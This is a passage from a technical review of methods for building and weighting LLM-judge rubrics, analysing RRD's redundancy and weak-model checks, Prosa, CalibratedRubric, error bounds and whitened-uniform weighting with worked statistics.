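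RIFT also defines redundancy differently from RRD. Its annotators ask whether removing a criterion would change what the rubric evaluates or only how it distributes points. They treat a criterion as redundant if another fully covers it, unless it is a prerequisite that tests something distinct. For example, a rubric can keep both "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests", even though code that passes its tests must also compile. RRD's prompt has no explicit exception for prerequisites, so a model that applied its subset rule literally would reject one of the two.

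Aich and colleagues tested whether a language model can recognize these faults by reading a rubric. They planted eight of the nine faults, one at a time, in 60 rubrics written by experts, then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the 480 damaged versions and the 60 originals. The model had to name the fault or answer that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it recognized only 18% of the originals as having no fault.

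RRD's model has an easier task because it only compares one criterion with a list. The result still gives reason to doubt a filter that relies on a model to interpret criteria. If the model wrongly flagged criteria as overlapping, RRD would discard useful ones and reach its limit too soon. In the monkey rubric, the filter made the opposite error and left duplicates in.

A simple measure of text similarity between criteria responded to planted redundancy but to none of the other faults. It could support the model's judgment, although the planted duplicates were straightforward paraphrases, which are easier to detect than most overlaps.

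*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, and a program removes only exact duplicates. The system does not use a model to merge criteria because a model that decides what is redundant may introduce its own bias, and because similar criteria from several roles may indicate that a point is important. The concern about bias applies equally to RRD. The argument from agreement is weaker there, because a single proposer writes all the criteria and can see the earlier ones, so repetition is not independent evidence that a criterion matters.

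Removing redundancy also matters less if the same process improves coverage. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared rubrics that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompt alone with rubrics it wrote after seeing human-written ones for similar questions. They scored the similarity of criteria from 0 to 1 and counted a match at 0.2 or above:

| | Prompt alone | With similar rubrics |
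|---|---|---|
| Human criteria with no generated match | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Generated criteria with no human match | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that resemble each other | 12.6% | 17.0% |

The examples made the rubrics more complete but also more repetitive. At a threshold of 0.1, the share of similar pairs rose from 48.5% to 66.3%. A threshold of 0.2 is low, so some of the pairs in the last row may share little more than vocabulary.

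The rubrics written with examples were more useful despite their repetition. On 300 HealthBench conversations, scores from the better of two versions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with scores from physicians' rubrics, compared with 0.43 for rubrics written from the prompt alone. Better coverage seems to have outweighed the repetition here.

One of their examples shows how repetition can distort a score. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if complications arise. The generated rubric gives 10 points for stressing the need for transfer to a better-equipped facility and deducts 10 for failing to stress it, so one piece of advice shifts the score by 20 points. RRD's overlap check should catch this, because Shen and colleagues tell the model to treat opposite wordings with the same effect as overlapping. The same rubric also deducts 10 points from a response for avoiding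 unsafe interventions, when it should add them. Neither of RRD's checks could detect that mistake, because the criterion doesn't repeat or contradict any other.

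## How can a weaker model reveal a criterion that points the wrong way?

To find inverted criteria without human preferences, RRD compares an answer from a strong model, GPT-4o, with one from a much weaker model, Llama3-8B. Shen and colleagues assume that GPT-4o's answer is better, so RRD discards any criterion on which Llama3-8B's answer scores higher.

### Four possible outcomes

The judge gives a verdict on the criterion for each answer, so one pair of answers has four possible outcomes:

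| GPT-4o's answer | Llama3-8B's answer | Which answer the criterion favours | What RRD does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | GPT-4o's | Keeps the criterion |
| Passes | Passes | Neither | Keeps the criterion |
| Fails | Fails | Neither | Keeps the criterion |
| Fails | Passes | Llama3-8B's | Discards the criterion |

The criterion "Explains the service in depth" points the wrong way for the sales email that should be as short as possible. RRD correctly discards it if Llama3-8B pads its email and GPT-4o writes only a few lines, but keeps it if GPT-4o writes the longer email.

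Shen and colleagues don't state how many pairs of answers they compare, but their appendix describes criteria that "systematically favor" the weaker model, which suggests more than one pair. In their reproduction, Sun and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the weak reference model and applied the rule to a single pair, rejecting any criterion that the weak answer passed and the strong answer failed.

### How often one comparison goes wrong

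Suppose that strong answers pass a criterion with probability $p_s$ and weak answers pass it with probability $p_w$. If the two verdicts are independent, the probability that one comparison leads RRD to discard the criterion is

$$P(\text{discard}) = (1-p_s)\,p_w$$

If 70% of strong answers and 40% of weak answers pass a sound criterion, the chance that a weak answer passes and a strong one fails is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. For an inverted criterion with the two rates swapped, the chance is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. A single comparison therefore misses the inverted criterion more often than it catches it, mainly because the two answers get the same verdict 46% of the time.

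The check's effect on a rubric depends on how common inverted criteria are. Suppose the proposer writes 100 criteria with these pass rates, ten of them inverted. On average, the check discards about four inverted criteria and eleven sound ones. Almost three quarters of the discarded criteria are sound, and the share of inverted criteria in the rubric falls only from 10% to about 7%.

Narrow criteria are harder to check. If 5% of strong answers and 20% of weak answers pass an inverted criterion, one comparison reveals the inversion only 19% of the time, because both answers usually fail. The splitting loop is designed to produce criteria that few answers pass, so this will be common.

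Real verdicts are also partly correlated, because a difficult prompt makes both answers more likely to fail. This makes ties more common and reduces both correct and mistaken rejections. In the extreme case, where the two verdicts agree as often as the pass rates allow, the check would never discard the sound criterion in the first example but would catch the inverted one only 30% of the time.

Errors can also come in groups. If RRD uses the same pair of answers to check every criterion for a prompt, and Llama3-8B wrote the better answer, the check will tend to discard the criteria that correctly favor that answer.

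### What more answers can fix

Comparing several answers from each model reduces the role of chance. The next table uses the same pass rates, 70% and 40%, and discards a criterion when more weak answers than strong ones pass it:

| Answers from each model | Sound criterion discarded | Inverted criterion discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 42% |
| 3 | 12% | 65% |
| 5 | 9% | 75% |
| 8 | 7% | 84% |
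| 20 | 2% | 96% |

The first few extra answers mostly help catch inverted criteria by breaking ties, while protecting sound criteria takes many more answers. RRD's sampled responses already include four GPT-4o answers to each prompt, so a larger comparison would mainly require more answers from the weak model, which take little compute to generate. However, the proposer sees the sampled responses when it writes the criteria, so those four answers may meet them more often than fresh answers would.

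Tkachenko and colleagues use a larger comparison in Rubricon. They take five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B, and their judge gives each verdict three times. For each criterion $c$, they calculate the difference between the average pass rates of the strong and weak answers:

$$e(c) = \bar{p}_{\text{strong}}(c) - \bar{p}_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

Rubricon removes a criterion if this difference is below −0.10. With the pass rates used above and a judge that always repeats its verdict, this rule would remove 11% of sound criteria and 70% of inverted ones. Because there are so few answers, the tolerance of 0.10 prevents removal in only one case, when three of the five strong answers and two of the three weak answers pass.

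Rubricon generates five candidate rubrics for each prompt and selects the one whose criteria have the highest average difference between strong and weak answers. To test the rubrics, it scores answers from eight other models and measures the rank correlation between these scores and those from an expert-written rubric. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation was 0.359 for all candidates and 0.364 for the selected ones. This gain is smaller than the standard error on any of the benchmarks, so there is little evidence that the difference identifies the better of several whole rubrics. It could still identify individual criteria that are badly wrong, because averaging over about 20 criteria would hide their effect.

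Rubricon's pruning stage had a somewhat larger effect. In the first round, it cut the average rubric from 31.0 to 26.7 criteria and raised the correlation from 0.395 to 0.408. On a benchmark of everyday consumer tasks, however, the correlation fell from 0.376 to 0.354. Pruning also removes criteria that a language model considers too easy for a weak or evasive answer to satisfy, so the gain can't be attributed to the comparison with a weaker model alone. Shen and colleagues don't test their version of the check separately either.

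### What more answers cannot fix

Comparing more answers gives a better estimate of how two models differ, but it doesn't show whether the stronger model is better in the respect the criterion measures. If GPT-4o regularly writes longer emails than Llama3-8B, the criterion "Explains the service in depth" will pass the check more reliably as the number of answers grows, even though the user asked for brevity.

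Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call the check a conservative sanity check and say that a stronger model's preference does not define quality. They warn that it can fail where people may prefer:

- caution;
- brevity;
- calibrated uncertainty, meaning confidence that matches how likely a statement is to be true;
- certain refusals.

The paper defends the check by citing evidence that GPT-4's judgments of open-ended answers agree with people's about as well as people agree with one another, and by pointing to the common practice of using a capable model to supervise the training of others. This evidence is only indirectly relevant because it concerns strong models as judges, whereas the check relies on a strong model's answers being better than a weaker model's on one particular criterion. For example, a model could judge brevity very well and still write long emails.

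For sensitive subjects, Shen and colleagues recommend turning the check off or replacing it in one of two ways. One is to compare the weak answer with answers from several strong models. They don't specify how to combine the results, and the choice matters. If RRD discarded a criterion only when the weak answer passed it and answers from three strong models all failed it, then at the earlier pass rates it would lose about 1% of sound criteria but catch only 15% of inverted ones. Using several models would also do little to correct for a habit they share, such as writing long answers.

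The other substitute is to exempt or recalibrate the types of criteria that the check is known to misjudge. This addresses the problem more directly, but someone has to recognize those types in advance.

In an example from Tkachenko and colleagues, a user's friend has eaten peanuts, his throat is swelling and he can hardly breathe. One criterion required the response not to state with absolute certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it by writing "What you're describing is anaphylaxis", while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed by writing that it "could be".

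Claude's answer scored 0.338 on the physicians' criteria, and Gemini's scored 0.208. The generated rubric at first also ranked Claude's answer higher, but it ranked Gemini's higher after Rubricon added this criterion and three others. Rubricon then removed the criterion about certainty because of the comparison with a weaker model, and the final rubric again ranked Claude's answer higher. The removal seems right here, since a hesitant answer could delay an ambulance.

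The second example is a question about whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is available in a Nigerian village. The same check removed a criterion that required the response to avoid definite diagnoses and to state that the response did not replace a consultation. An answer that omitted this disclaimer and gave practical advice about seeking professional care scored higher on the physicians' rubric.

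Both criteria concern caution or uncertainty, which Shen and colleagues list among the likely failures. Removing them brought the generated rubric closer to the physicians' judgment. But a criterion about certainty could be essential for a patient with vague symptoms and several possible diagnoses, and the check would remove it too if the stronger model tended to sound more certain than the weaker one.

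A large gap in ability makes it more likely that the stronger model's answer is better overall, but a criterion that passes the check by ranking GPT-4o's answers above Llama3-8B's may not correctly rank two good answers. On JudgeBench, Shen and colleagues' main test of judging, GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair.

### The same check in exam statistics

Examiners use a similar measure, the discrimination index, to find faulty questions. They rank students by their total scores and compare how often the high-scoring and low-scoring groups answer a question correctly:

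$$D = U - L$$

Here $U$ is the proportion of the upper group who answer correctly, and $L$ is the proportion of the lower group. The index runs from −1 to 1. *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, a study of exams for senior medical students, compares the top and bottom 27% of the class. It rates values above 0.4 as excellent, 0.3 to 0.39 as good, 0.2 to 0.29 as acceptable and 0 to 0.19 as poor. A negative value means weaker students did better on the question than stronger ones, usually because the question is faulty.

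A question with the pass rates in the earlier example would have an index of 0.30 if it were sound and −0.30 if it were inverted. But an exam provides many more answers than RRD's check does. In a class of 200, each group has 54 students, and a sound question with these rates would get a negative index less than once in a thousand exams. With only one answer from each group, it would get one 12% of the time.

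Negative values are uncommon in established exams. *Effective use of Item Analysis to improve the Reliability and Validity* reports 28 of 800 questions from eight medical exams, or 3.5%. Possible causes include vague wording, controversial subjects and poorly chosen wrong options. The examiners scrutinize all such questions and drop them from their question bank. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, a study of veterinary exams, recommends reviewing questions with an index below 0.10, because the question may be flawed or the answer key wrong. RRD has no review stage, so nobody finds out why a criterion favoured the weaker model.

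A negative index has more than one explanation. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a guide for health and social research, describes questions with a negative index as poorly designed. *Item Analysis Interpretation*, a guide on the Real Statistics website, adds that a question may be valid but test a different skill from the rest of the exam. It advises examiners who find many negative values to group the questions by skill and calculate the index for each group. Shen and colleagues' proposed exemptions follow similar reasoning, since a model can be weaker overall but better at being brief or admitting uncertainty.

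In one respect, RRD's check has a sounder basis than the exam index, because its ordering of the two models comes from outside the rubric. Examiners sort students into the two groups by their scores on the exam being checked, so a badly designed exam can misidentify the best students.

### Prosa uses a ranking of 16 models

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that filters criteria without splitting them and replaces the weak reference model with a ranking. It contains 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese between real users and a chatbot. GPT-5.2 read answers from three strong models, including itself, then used a translation of RRD's initial prompt to write 12,920 criteria, about 13 per conversation. Three judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4, applied every criterion to answers from 16 models.

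Malaquias Junior and colleagues used five filters:

1. The trivial filter removes a criterion that all 16 models pass.
2. The impossible filter removes a criterion that all 16 models fail.
3. The misaligned filter removes a criterion that the two highest-ranked models fail and the lowest-ranked model passes.
4. The unstable filter removes a criterion if its verdict changes when one judge evaluates the same model three times.
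5. The last filter drops any question that has no criteria left.

The first three filters require at least two of the three judges to agree. Together, the filters removed 4,512 criteria (34.9%) and 19 questions, leaving 8,408 criteria.

The misaligned filter is the counterpart of RRD's check. It removes a criterion only when two strong models fail it, so it removes fewer sound criteria by mistake but also catches fewer inverted ones. At the earlier pass rates, and assuming independent verdicts, it would remove 3.6% of sound criteria and 25% of inverted ones.

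Malaquias Junior and colleagues report how many criteria the filters removed in total, but not how many each filter removed. All three judges gave the same verdict in 87.6% of cases before filtering and 83.8% afterwards, which implies that they agreed in about 95% of cases on the removed criteria. So most of these criteria were probably trivial or impossible, and only a minority were inverted or unstable.

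**Agreement between judges.** The researchers compared the rankings that the three judges produced. The second column gives the number of models with the same rank under both judges, for the two judges who disagreed most:

| Scoring method | Models with the same rank | Average gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 7 of 16 | 2.24 points |
| All criteria | 14 of 16 | 2.22 points |
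| Filtered criteria | 16 of 16 | 3.26 points |

Most of the improvement came from using separate criteria, before any filtering. The rise from 14 to 16 with filtering reflects only one resolved disagreement about one pair of models. Before filtering, the average rank correlation between judges was 0.998, the value expected if a single judge had swapped two neighbouring models.

**The wider gap.** Malaquias Junior and colleagues describe the 47% increase in the average gap, from 2.22 to 3.26 points, as an improvement in the benchmark's power to tell models apart. Simple arithmetic accounts for all of it. A model's score is the percentage of criteria that it satisfies, so removing criteria that don't separate the models makes every remaining difference a larger share of the total. If none of the removed criteria had separated any models, the gap would have become

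$$2.22 \times \frac{12{,}920}{8{,}408} \approx 3.41$$

The observed gap was slightly smaller than this. The top model satisfied about 4,300 more criteria than the bottom model before filtering and about 4,110 more afterwards, so the filters removed slightly more evidence for the ranking than against it.

Removing trivial criteria increases the differences between models and the margin of error by the same factor, so the differences are no more certain. It does save money, because the judge has fewer criteria to apply. The reported increase in the distance between the first and last models, from 33.3 to 48.9 points, isn't separate evidence, because the average gap is this distance divided by 15.

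The misaligned filter uses the models' ranking to select the criteria that contribute to that ranking. Every criterion it removes is one that the bottom model passed and the top two failed, so each removal reinforces the existing order. If the initial criteria underrated a model and placed it last, the filter would remove some of the evidence in its favour.

GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria, supplied one of the answers they were based on, and ranked first in the final results. If it was also one of the top two models used to filter the criteria, its failures helped determine which ones were classed as misaligned. The three judges are also among the 16 ranked models, but all three produced the same ranking, which suggests that none raised its own position.

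Ranking the models on half of the conversations and using that ranking to filter the criteria for the other half would reduce the circularity. But a bias shared by all the criteria would remain, and detecting it would require human judgments. Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human preferences to future work, so their results show that three judges can agree on a ranking, but not that people would agree with it.

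The filters can also become outdated. Prosa's published criteria are fixed, so a later model that satisfies one of the "impossible" criteria gets no credit for it.

### CalibratedRubric keeps criteria that judges apply consistently

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also filters a given set of criteria by how a group of systems performs on them. It starts from an earlier method that kept a criterion only if all judges agreed about every system's answer. That test becomes stricter as the number of systems grows. If three judges each err 4.5% of the time, about 26% of criteria survive with ten systems but only 6.5% with 20, even though the quality of the criteria is the same.

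CalibratedRubric replaces this rule with an estimate of how consistently judges can apply the criterion. If all judges agree on $n_{\text{agree}}$ of $n_{\text{total}}$ answers, the estimate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1+n_{\text{agree}}}{2+n_{\text{total}}}$$

At the strictest setting, the method keeps a criterion if this value is at least 0.80. With 15 answers, the judges must agree on at least 13 (0.82), because agreement on 12 gives only 0.76. With six answers, agreement on five gives only 0.75, so the new rule again requires the judges to agree on all six.

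On a legal benchmark with human verdicts, this filter raised agreement (kappa) between the judges' majority verdicts and people's from 0.604 to 0.743. It leaves out criteria on which the judges are more likely to be wrong, but doesn't make the judges themselves more accurate. Judges can still agree with one another while making the same mistake. A criterion's consistency was only weakly correlated with its agreement with people (0.127), and the judges gave positive verdicts 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people.

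A second filter removes criteria on which every system gets the same verdict. A third is meant to find inverted criteria with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The probability that system $i$ satisfies criterion $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is its slope, which describes how quickly the pass rate rises with ability. If the slope is negative, better systems pass less often, so the criterion is inverted. In principle, this is a more thorough version of RRD's check, because it uses the results of all the systems instead of one strong and one weak answer.

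Chen, Sun and colleagues propose discarding criteria whose slopes are zero or negative, but their fitting procedure allows only positive slopes, so the filter cannot remove anything. An inverted criterion would probably get a low slope, which would only reduce its influence. Even this protection is weak with so few systems. In five of the six sets of results, two standard statistical tests favoured a simpler model that gives every criterion the same slope.

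The final step selects a small set of criteria that are most informative about systems across the range of ability. For one group of financial tasks, 49 selected criteria reached a rank correlation of 0.95 with the reference ranking, while random selection took 131 criteria to reach the same correlation. But the reference ranking came from other criteria in the same collection. If most criteria in the collection rewarded length, for example, both rankings would favour longer answers and the correlation would still be high.

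## Why should more criteria, less correlated, give better verdicts?

The argument for a longer rubric is the same as the argument for a larger jury. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror is right slightly more often than wrong and errs independently of the others, the majority is right more often than any one juror, and its accuracy rises with the size of the jury.

When a judge compares two responses, a criterion that only one of them satisfies counts as a vote for that response. Suppose each criterion favours the better response 65% of the time, and the errors are independent:

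| Number of criteria | How often the majority favours the better response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 7 | 80% |
| 20 (ties settled by a coin toss) | 91% |

On JudgeBench, RRD's rubrics grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, so this simple model predicts a large gain. The prediction depends on the errors being independent, which is rarely true of criteria written for the same prompt.

### The two assumptions and the error bound

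Shen and colleagues make the argument precise with an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict. Let $Y$ be the true preference, +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is, and let $\hat{Y}_k$ be the vote of criterion $k$ on the same scale. They make two assumptions:

- **Positive edge.** The edge $\mu_k$ is the average vote of criterion $k$ when the first response is better, and it must be above zero. When the second response is better, the average vote is $-\mu_k$. A criterion that votes correctly 65% of the time and incorrectly 35% of the time has an edge of 0.3.
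- **Bounded correlation.** The noise $Z_k = \hat{Y}_k - \mu_k Y$ is the part of the vote that the true preference doesn't explain. Its variance is limited, and the noise in any two criteria has a correlation whose size stays below some limit $\rho < 1$. The noise must also be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more likely than under a bell curve.

If the noise has the same covariances whichever response is better, the bound is

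$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w\cdot\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\, w}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $\mu$ is the list of edges, so $w\cdot\mu$ is the better response's average lead in the weighted vote. The covariance matrix of the noise, $\Sigma$, has each criterion's variance on its diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere, so $w^\top\Sigma\,w$ is the variance of the total noise. The bound therefore falls when the average lead grows relative to the noise.

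The derivation has four steps:

1. Suppose the first response is better. The weighted vote is $w\cdot\mu + w\cdot Z$, so the verdict is wrong or tied only if the noise $w\cdot Z$ is at or below $-w\cdot\mu$.
2. For any positive number $\lambda$, this happens exactly when $e^{-\lambda\, w\cdot Z}$ is at least $e^{\lambda\, w\cdot\mu}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average of the first quantity divided by the second.
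3. Because the noise is sub-Gaussian, that average is at most $e^{\lambda^2 V/2}$, where $V = w^\top\Sigma\,w$. The probability is therefore at most $e^{\lambda^2 V/2 - \lambda\, w\cdot\mu}$.
4. This limit is lowest at $\lambda = w\cdot\mu / V$, which gives the bound. The same reasoning applies when the second response is better.

(Strictly, step 3 needs a "variance proxy", which can be larger than the variance. For a single vote with an edge of 0.3, the variance is 0.91 and the smallest valid proxy is about 0.97. Shen and colleagues use the covariance matrix for both, and the calculations below follow them.)

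Each part of RRD is meant to improve one term of the bound:

| Step | Term | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting coarse criteria | $w\cdot\mu$ | Adds criteria with positive edges |
| Discarding inverted criteria | $\mu$ | Removes negative edges |
| Discarding overlapping criteria | $\Sigma$ | Removes large covariances |
| Setting the weights | $w$ | Keeps groups of similar criteria from dominating |

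Inverted criteria greatly raise the bound in this model. Suppose 20 equally weighted, independent criteria all have edges of size 0.3, but five of them point the wrong way. The bound is 0.78, and removing those five lowers it to 0.48, even though the rubric is shorter.

The formula also shows why a criterion that ties on most pairs can be worth adding if it is accurate on the rest. A criterion that never ties and has an edge of 0.3 has a variance of 0.91. Suppose a narrower criterion separates only 40% of pairs but is right in three quarters of those. Its edge is only 0.2, but its variance is 0.36, so its ratio of squared edge to variance is slightly higher (0.11 compared with 0.10).

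When every criterion has the same weight, however, a new criterion needs more than a positive edge to improve the bound. Seven independent criteria with edges of 0.3 give a bound of 0.71. Adding 13 that always vote but are right only 52.5% of the time worsens it to 0.82, even though all 20 edges are positive, because the new criteria add more noise than signal. A single extra criterion that always votes would improve the bound for the original seven only if its edge were above about 0.16, roughly half of theirs. RRD's filters don't test for this, because the comparison with a weaker model screens for negative edges, and a criterion with almost no edge will usually pass it.

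### How correlation limits the gain

The effect of correlation is easiest to see when all $m$ criteria have the same weight, edge $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The bound then becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The second fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. It equals $m$ when the criteria are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.2, 20 criteria count as only 4.2 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise the effective number above five.

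With an edge of 0.3 and a variance of 0.91, the results are:

| | 7 criteria | 20 criteria | Limit as criteria are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, no correlation | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Bound, correlation of 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimated error rate, no correlation | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Estimated error rate, correlation of 0.2 | 29% | 26% | 24% |

The last row assumes that the total noise follows a bell curve. Correlation between errors removes most of the benefit of a longer rubric. Going from 7 to 20 criteria cuts the estimated error rate by 11 percentage points when the errors are independent, but by only 3 when their correlation is 0.2.

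The bound is very loose. A limit of 0.78 allows a judge to be wrong in 78% of comparisons, which is worse than tossing a coin. With these edges, the bound falls below 0.5 only if there are at least 15 independent criteria, and it never does if the correlation is above about 0.07. The bound can therefore show which changes to a rubric should help, but it guarantees nothing about the accuracy of a rubric of realistic size.

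Measured correlations between criteria vary widely. Across four datasets, Yazdani and colleagues found average correlations of 0.04 to 0.12 between the criteria for a prompt. The lowest correlation in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* is 0.45. At that level, the benchmark's five criteria would be worth only 1.8 independent ones if all the correlation came from noise. But some of the correlation in both cases must come from real differences in quality, since a good response tends to satisfy many criteria at once. The bound concerns only the correlation that remains after accounting for the true preference.

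### Whitened-uniform weights

If the edges were known, the best weights would be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Estimating the edges requires examples in which the better response is already known, and RRD is designed to work without them. (*Support Vector Rubrics* learns its weights from such examples.) Shen and colleagues instead use

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ converts the correlated votes into the same number of uncorrelated combinations, each with a variance of 1. Statisticians call this whitening. The method gives every whitened combination the same weight and then converts the result back into weights for the original criteria, hence "whitened-uniform".

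Suppose three criteria have equal variances. The first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is unrelated to them:

| Weighting | First two criteria | Third criterion | Signal relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 each | 1 | 1.96 |
| Whitened-uniform | 0.745 each | 1 | 2.07 |
| Best, if all edges are equal | 0.556 each | 1 | 2.11 |

The last column is the ratio $(w\cdot\mu)^2 / w^\top\Sigma\,w$, with every edge and variance set to 1 for comparison. Whitened-uniform weights achieve about 70% of the possible improvement, but even the full improvement would be small.

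Whitened-uniform weights can still change a verdict. Suppose a long draft of the sales email cites a case study, a statistic and a well-known client, while a short draft addresses the right audience and stays within the word limit. The three evidence criteria have pairwise correlations of 0.8, and the other two are uncorrelated with each other and with those three. With equal weights, the long draft wins 3 to 2. With whitened-uniform weights, each evidence criterion counts 0.62 and each of the other two counts 1, so the short draft wins 2 to 1.86.

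The weighting only partly corrects for repetition. As the correlation within a group approaches 1, the total weight of its $n$ criteria approaches $\sqrt{n}$. Four near-copies of one criterion therefore count about twice as much as a single criterion, when they should count the same, so RRD still needs its overlap check.

Shen and colleagues prove that these weights are the best choice in the worst case if the whitened edges, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mu$, are all zero or positive and are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that there is no reason to expect any one edge to be larger than another. The overall size of the edges is fixed, but nobody knows how it is distributed among the whitened combinations.

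The worst case is then one in which a single combination of criteria carries all the signal. Equal whitened weights are the safest choice because they always give that combination some weight. But the guarantee is weak, because in this case their signal-to-noise ratio is only $1/m$ of what the best weights would achieve, or 5% for a rubric with 20 criteria.

### Can eight responses show which criteria are correlated?

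The method needs an estimate of $\Sigma$ for every prompt, because each prompt has its own criteria. Shen and colleagues prove that the estimate improves as the number of responses grows, but they don't report how many they used. If they used the eight sampled responses, the formula cannot work as written for a rubric of 20 criteria.

Eight responses can vary in at most seven independent directions around their average. A covariance matrix for 20 criteria has 20 directions, so at least 13 have an estimated variance of zero. Calculating $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ requires dividing by the square root of the variance in each direction, which is impossible when any variance is zero. Comparing the responses in pairs doesn't help, because all 28 differences come from the same eight responses. The calculation needs at least 21 responses, and many more to be reliable. With only eight responses, the measured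 correlation between two unrelated criteria typically differs from zero by almost 0.4.

A programmer can avoid the problem by adding a small constant to every variance, but its size then largely determines the weights. Suppose the programmer scales each criterion to a variance of 1 and adds 0.01. The 13 empty directions are multiplied by 10, while the seven that contain data are multiplied by about 0.6 on average. Most of the weighting would therefore reflect directions in which the sampled responses did not differ. A very large constant brings back equal weights. Shen and colleagues don't mention any correction.

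Even one criterion that gives every response the same verdict causes the same problem, because its variance is zero. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, between 52% and 81% of criteria gave identical verdicts for all the answers in a group. RRD's splitting should make criteria that every response passes less common, but the loop leaves alone those that every response fails.

Even when criteria are uncorrelated, their variance affects their weights, because each weight is proportional to one divided by the criterion's standard deviation. A criterion that one response in eight satisfies counts about 1.5 times as much as one that half of the responses satisfy. The narrow criteria that the loop produces therefore get extra weight just because few responses satisfy them. Scaling all the criteria to the same variance first would prevent this, but the published formula uses covariances.

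### Weights can become negative

Shen and colleagues define a rubric as having no negative weights, but the whitened-uniform formula can produce them. Suppose three criteria have equal variances, and the first has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. The formula gives weights of −1.21, 2.07 and 2.07, so a response loses points for satisfying the first criterion. If the two 0.7 correlations are varied together, the first weight is negative whenever they exceed two thirds.

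A bundled criterion and its two halves have this pattern. Suppose 80% of responses name George Washington as the first U.S. president and, independently, 80% mention that he served two terms, so 64% do both. If the rubric contains all three criteria, the bundled one gets −0.19 times the weight of each half. Its weight is negative whenever more than about 72% of responses satisfy each half. A loop that keeps the old criterion after a split could produce this combination unless the overlap check catches it.

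The negative weight is harmless in this example because a response that states both facts still scores higher (1.81) than one that states either fact alone (1). But with the weights of −1.21 and 2.07, a response that meets the first two criteria scores 0.86, less than half the score of a response that meets only the second.

These cases also violate the proof's assumption that no whitened edge is negative. If all the edges are equal, the whitened edges are proportional to the whitened-uniform weights, so a negative weight means a negative whitened edge. The assumption can therefore fail even when every original criterion has a positive edge.

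### Correlation doesn't reveal importance

According to Shen and colleagues, developers can measure redundancy between criteria without knowing which responses are better, because redundancy is a property of the rubric. But the bound requires the covariance of the noise alone, and verdicts without labels don't show whether two criteria agree because they share errors or because they are both right.

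Suppose two criteria each favour the better response 80% of the time, with independent errors, and a third is no better than a coin toss. The first two have a correlation of 0.36 because they are usually both right. Whitened-uniform weights for these votes are 0.86, 0.86 and 1, so the useless criterion gets the largest weight. This example is a statistical version of the objection in *Many Voices, One Reward* that agreement between criteria may indicate importance.

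*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a related problem with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a heading, a friendly closing and the correct answer all count equally, a response that names the wrong city but has the heading and the closing can beat one that only says "Paris". Lowering the weights of correlated criteria doesn't help if the heading and the closing are uncorrelated.

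Their alternative is to ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, asking in both orders. If the model chooses the same criterion both times, the method records that it is $\alpha$ times as important as the other. Otherwise, the two count as equally important. The weights are the principal eigenvector of the resulting table. If the recorded ratios are consistent, the weights reproduce them exactly. With $\alpha = 3$, the correct city gets a weight of 0.6 and the heading and closing get 0.2 each, so "Paris" wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model makes them again. A rubric of 20 criteria needs at least 380 queries, but they are made only once per prompt.

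Shen and colleagues also acknowledge the problem. They recommend using weights assigned by a language model when one criterion clearly dominates, and whitened-uniform weights when quality depends on many criteria. The second recommendation has mixed support from separate tests. Yang and colleagues measured gains of about one to three points over equal weights, but Qian and colleagues found no consistent gain over importance scores.

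Even a correct measure of importance may not be the best weight, because an important criterion doesn't affect the comparison when both responses satisfy it. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the importance weights supplied with a benchmark did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and no better in two. Weights learned from labelled examples did better in nine of the ten, but they require the labels that RRD is designed to avoid.

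### Rubric Response Theory treats agreement as evidence

Yazdani and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to correlation. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT, September 2026), treats a rubric as an exam and estimates the quality of each answer from its full pattern of verdicts. Like CalibratedRubric, it uses item response theory. The probability that answer $i$ satisfies criterion $j$ is

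$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big)$$

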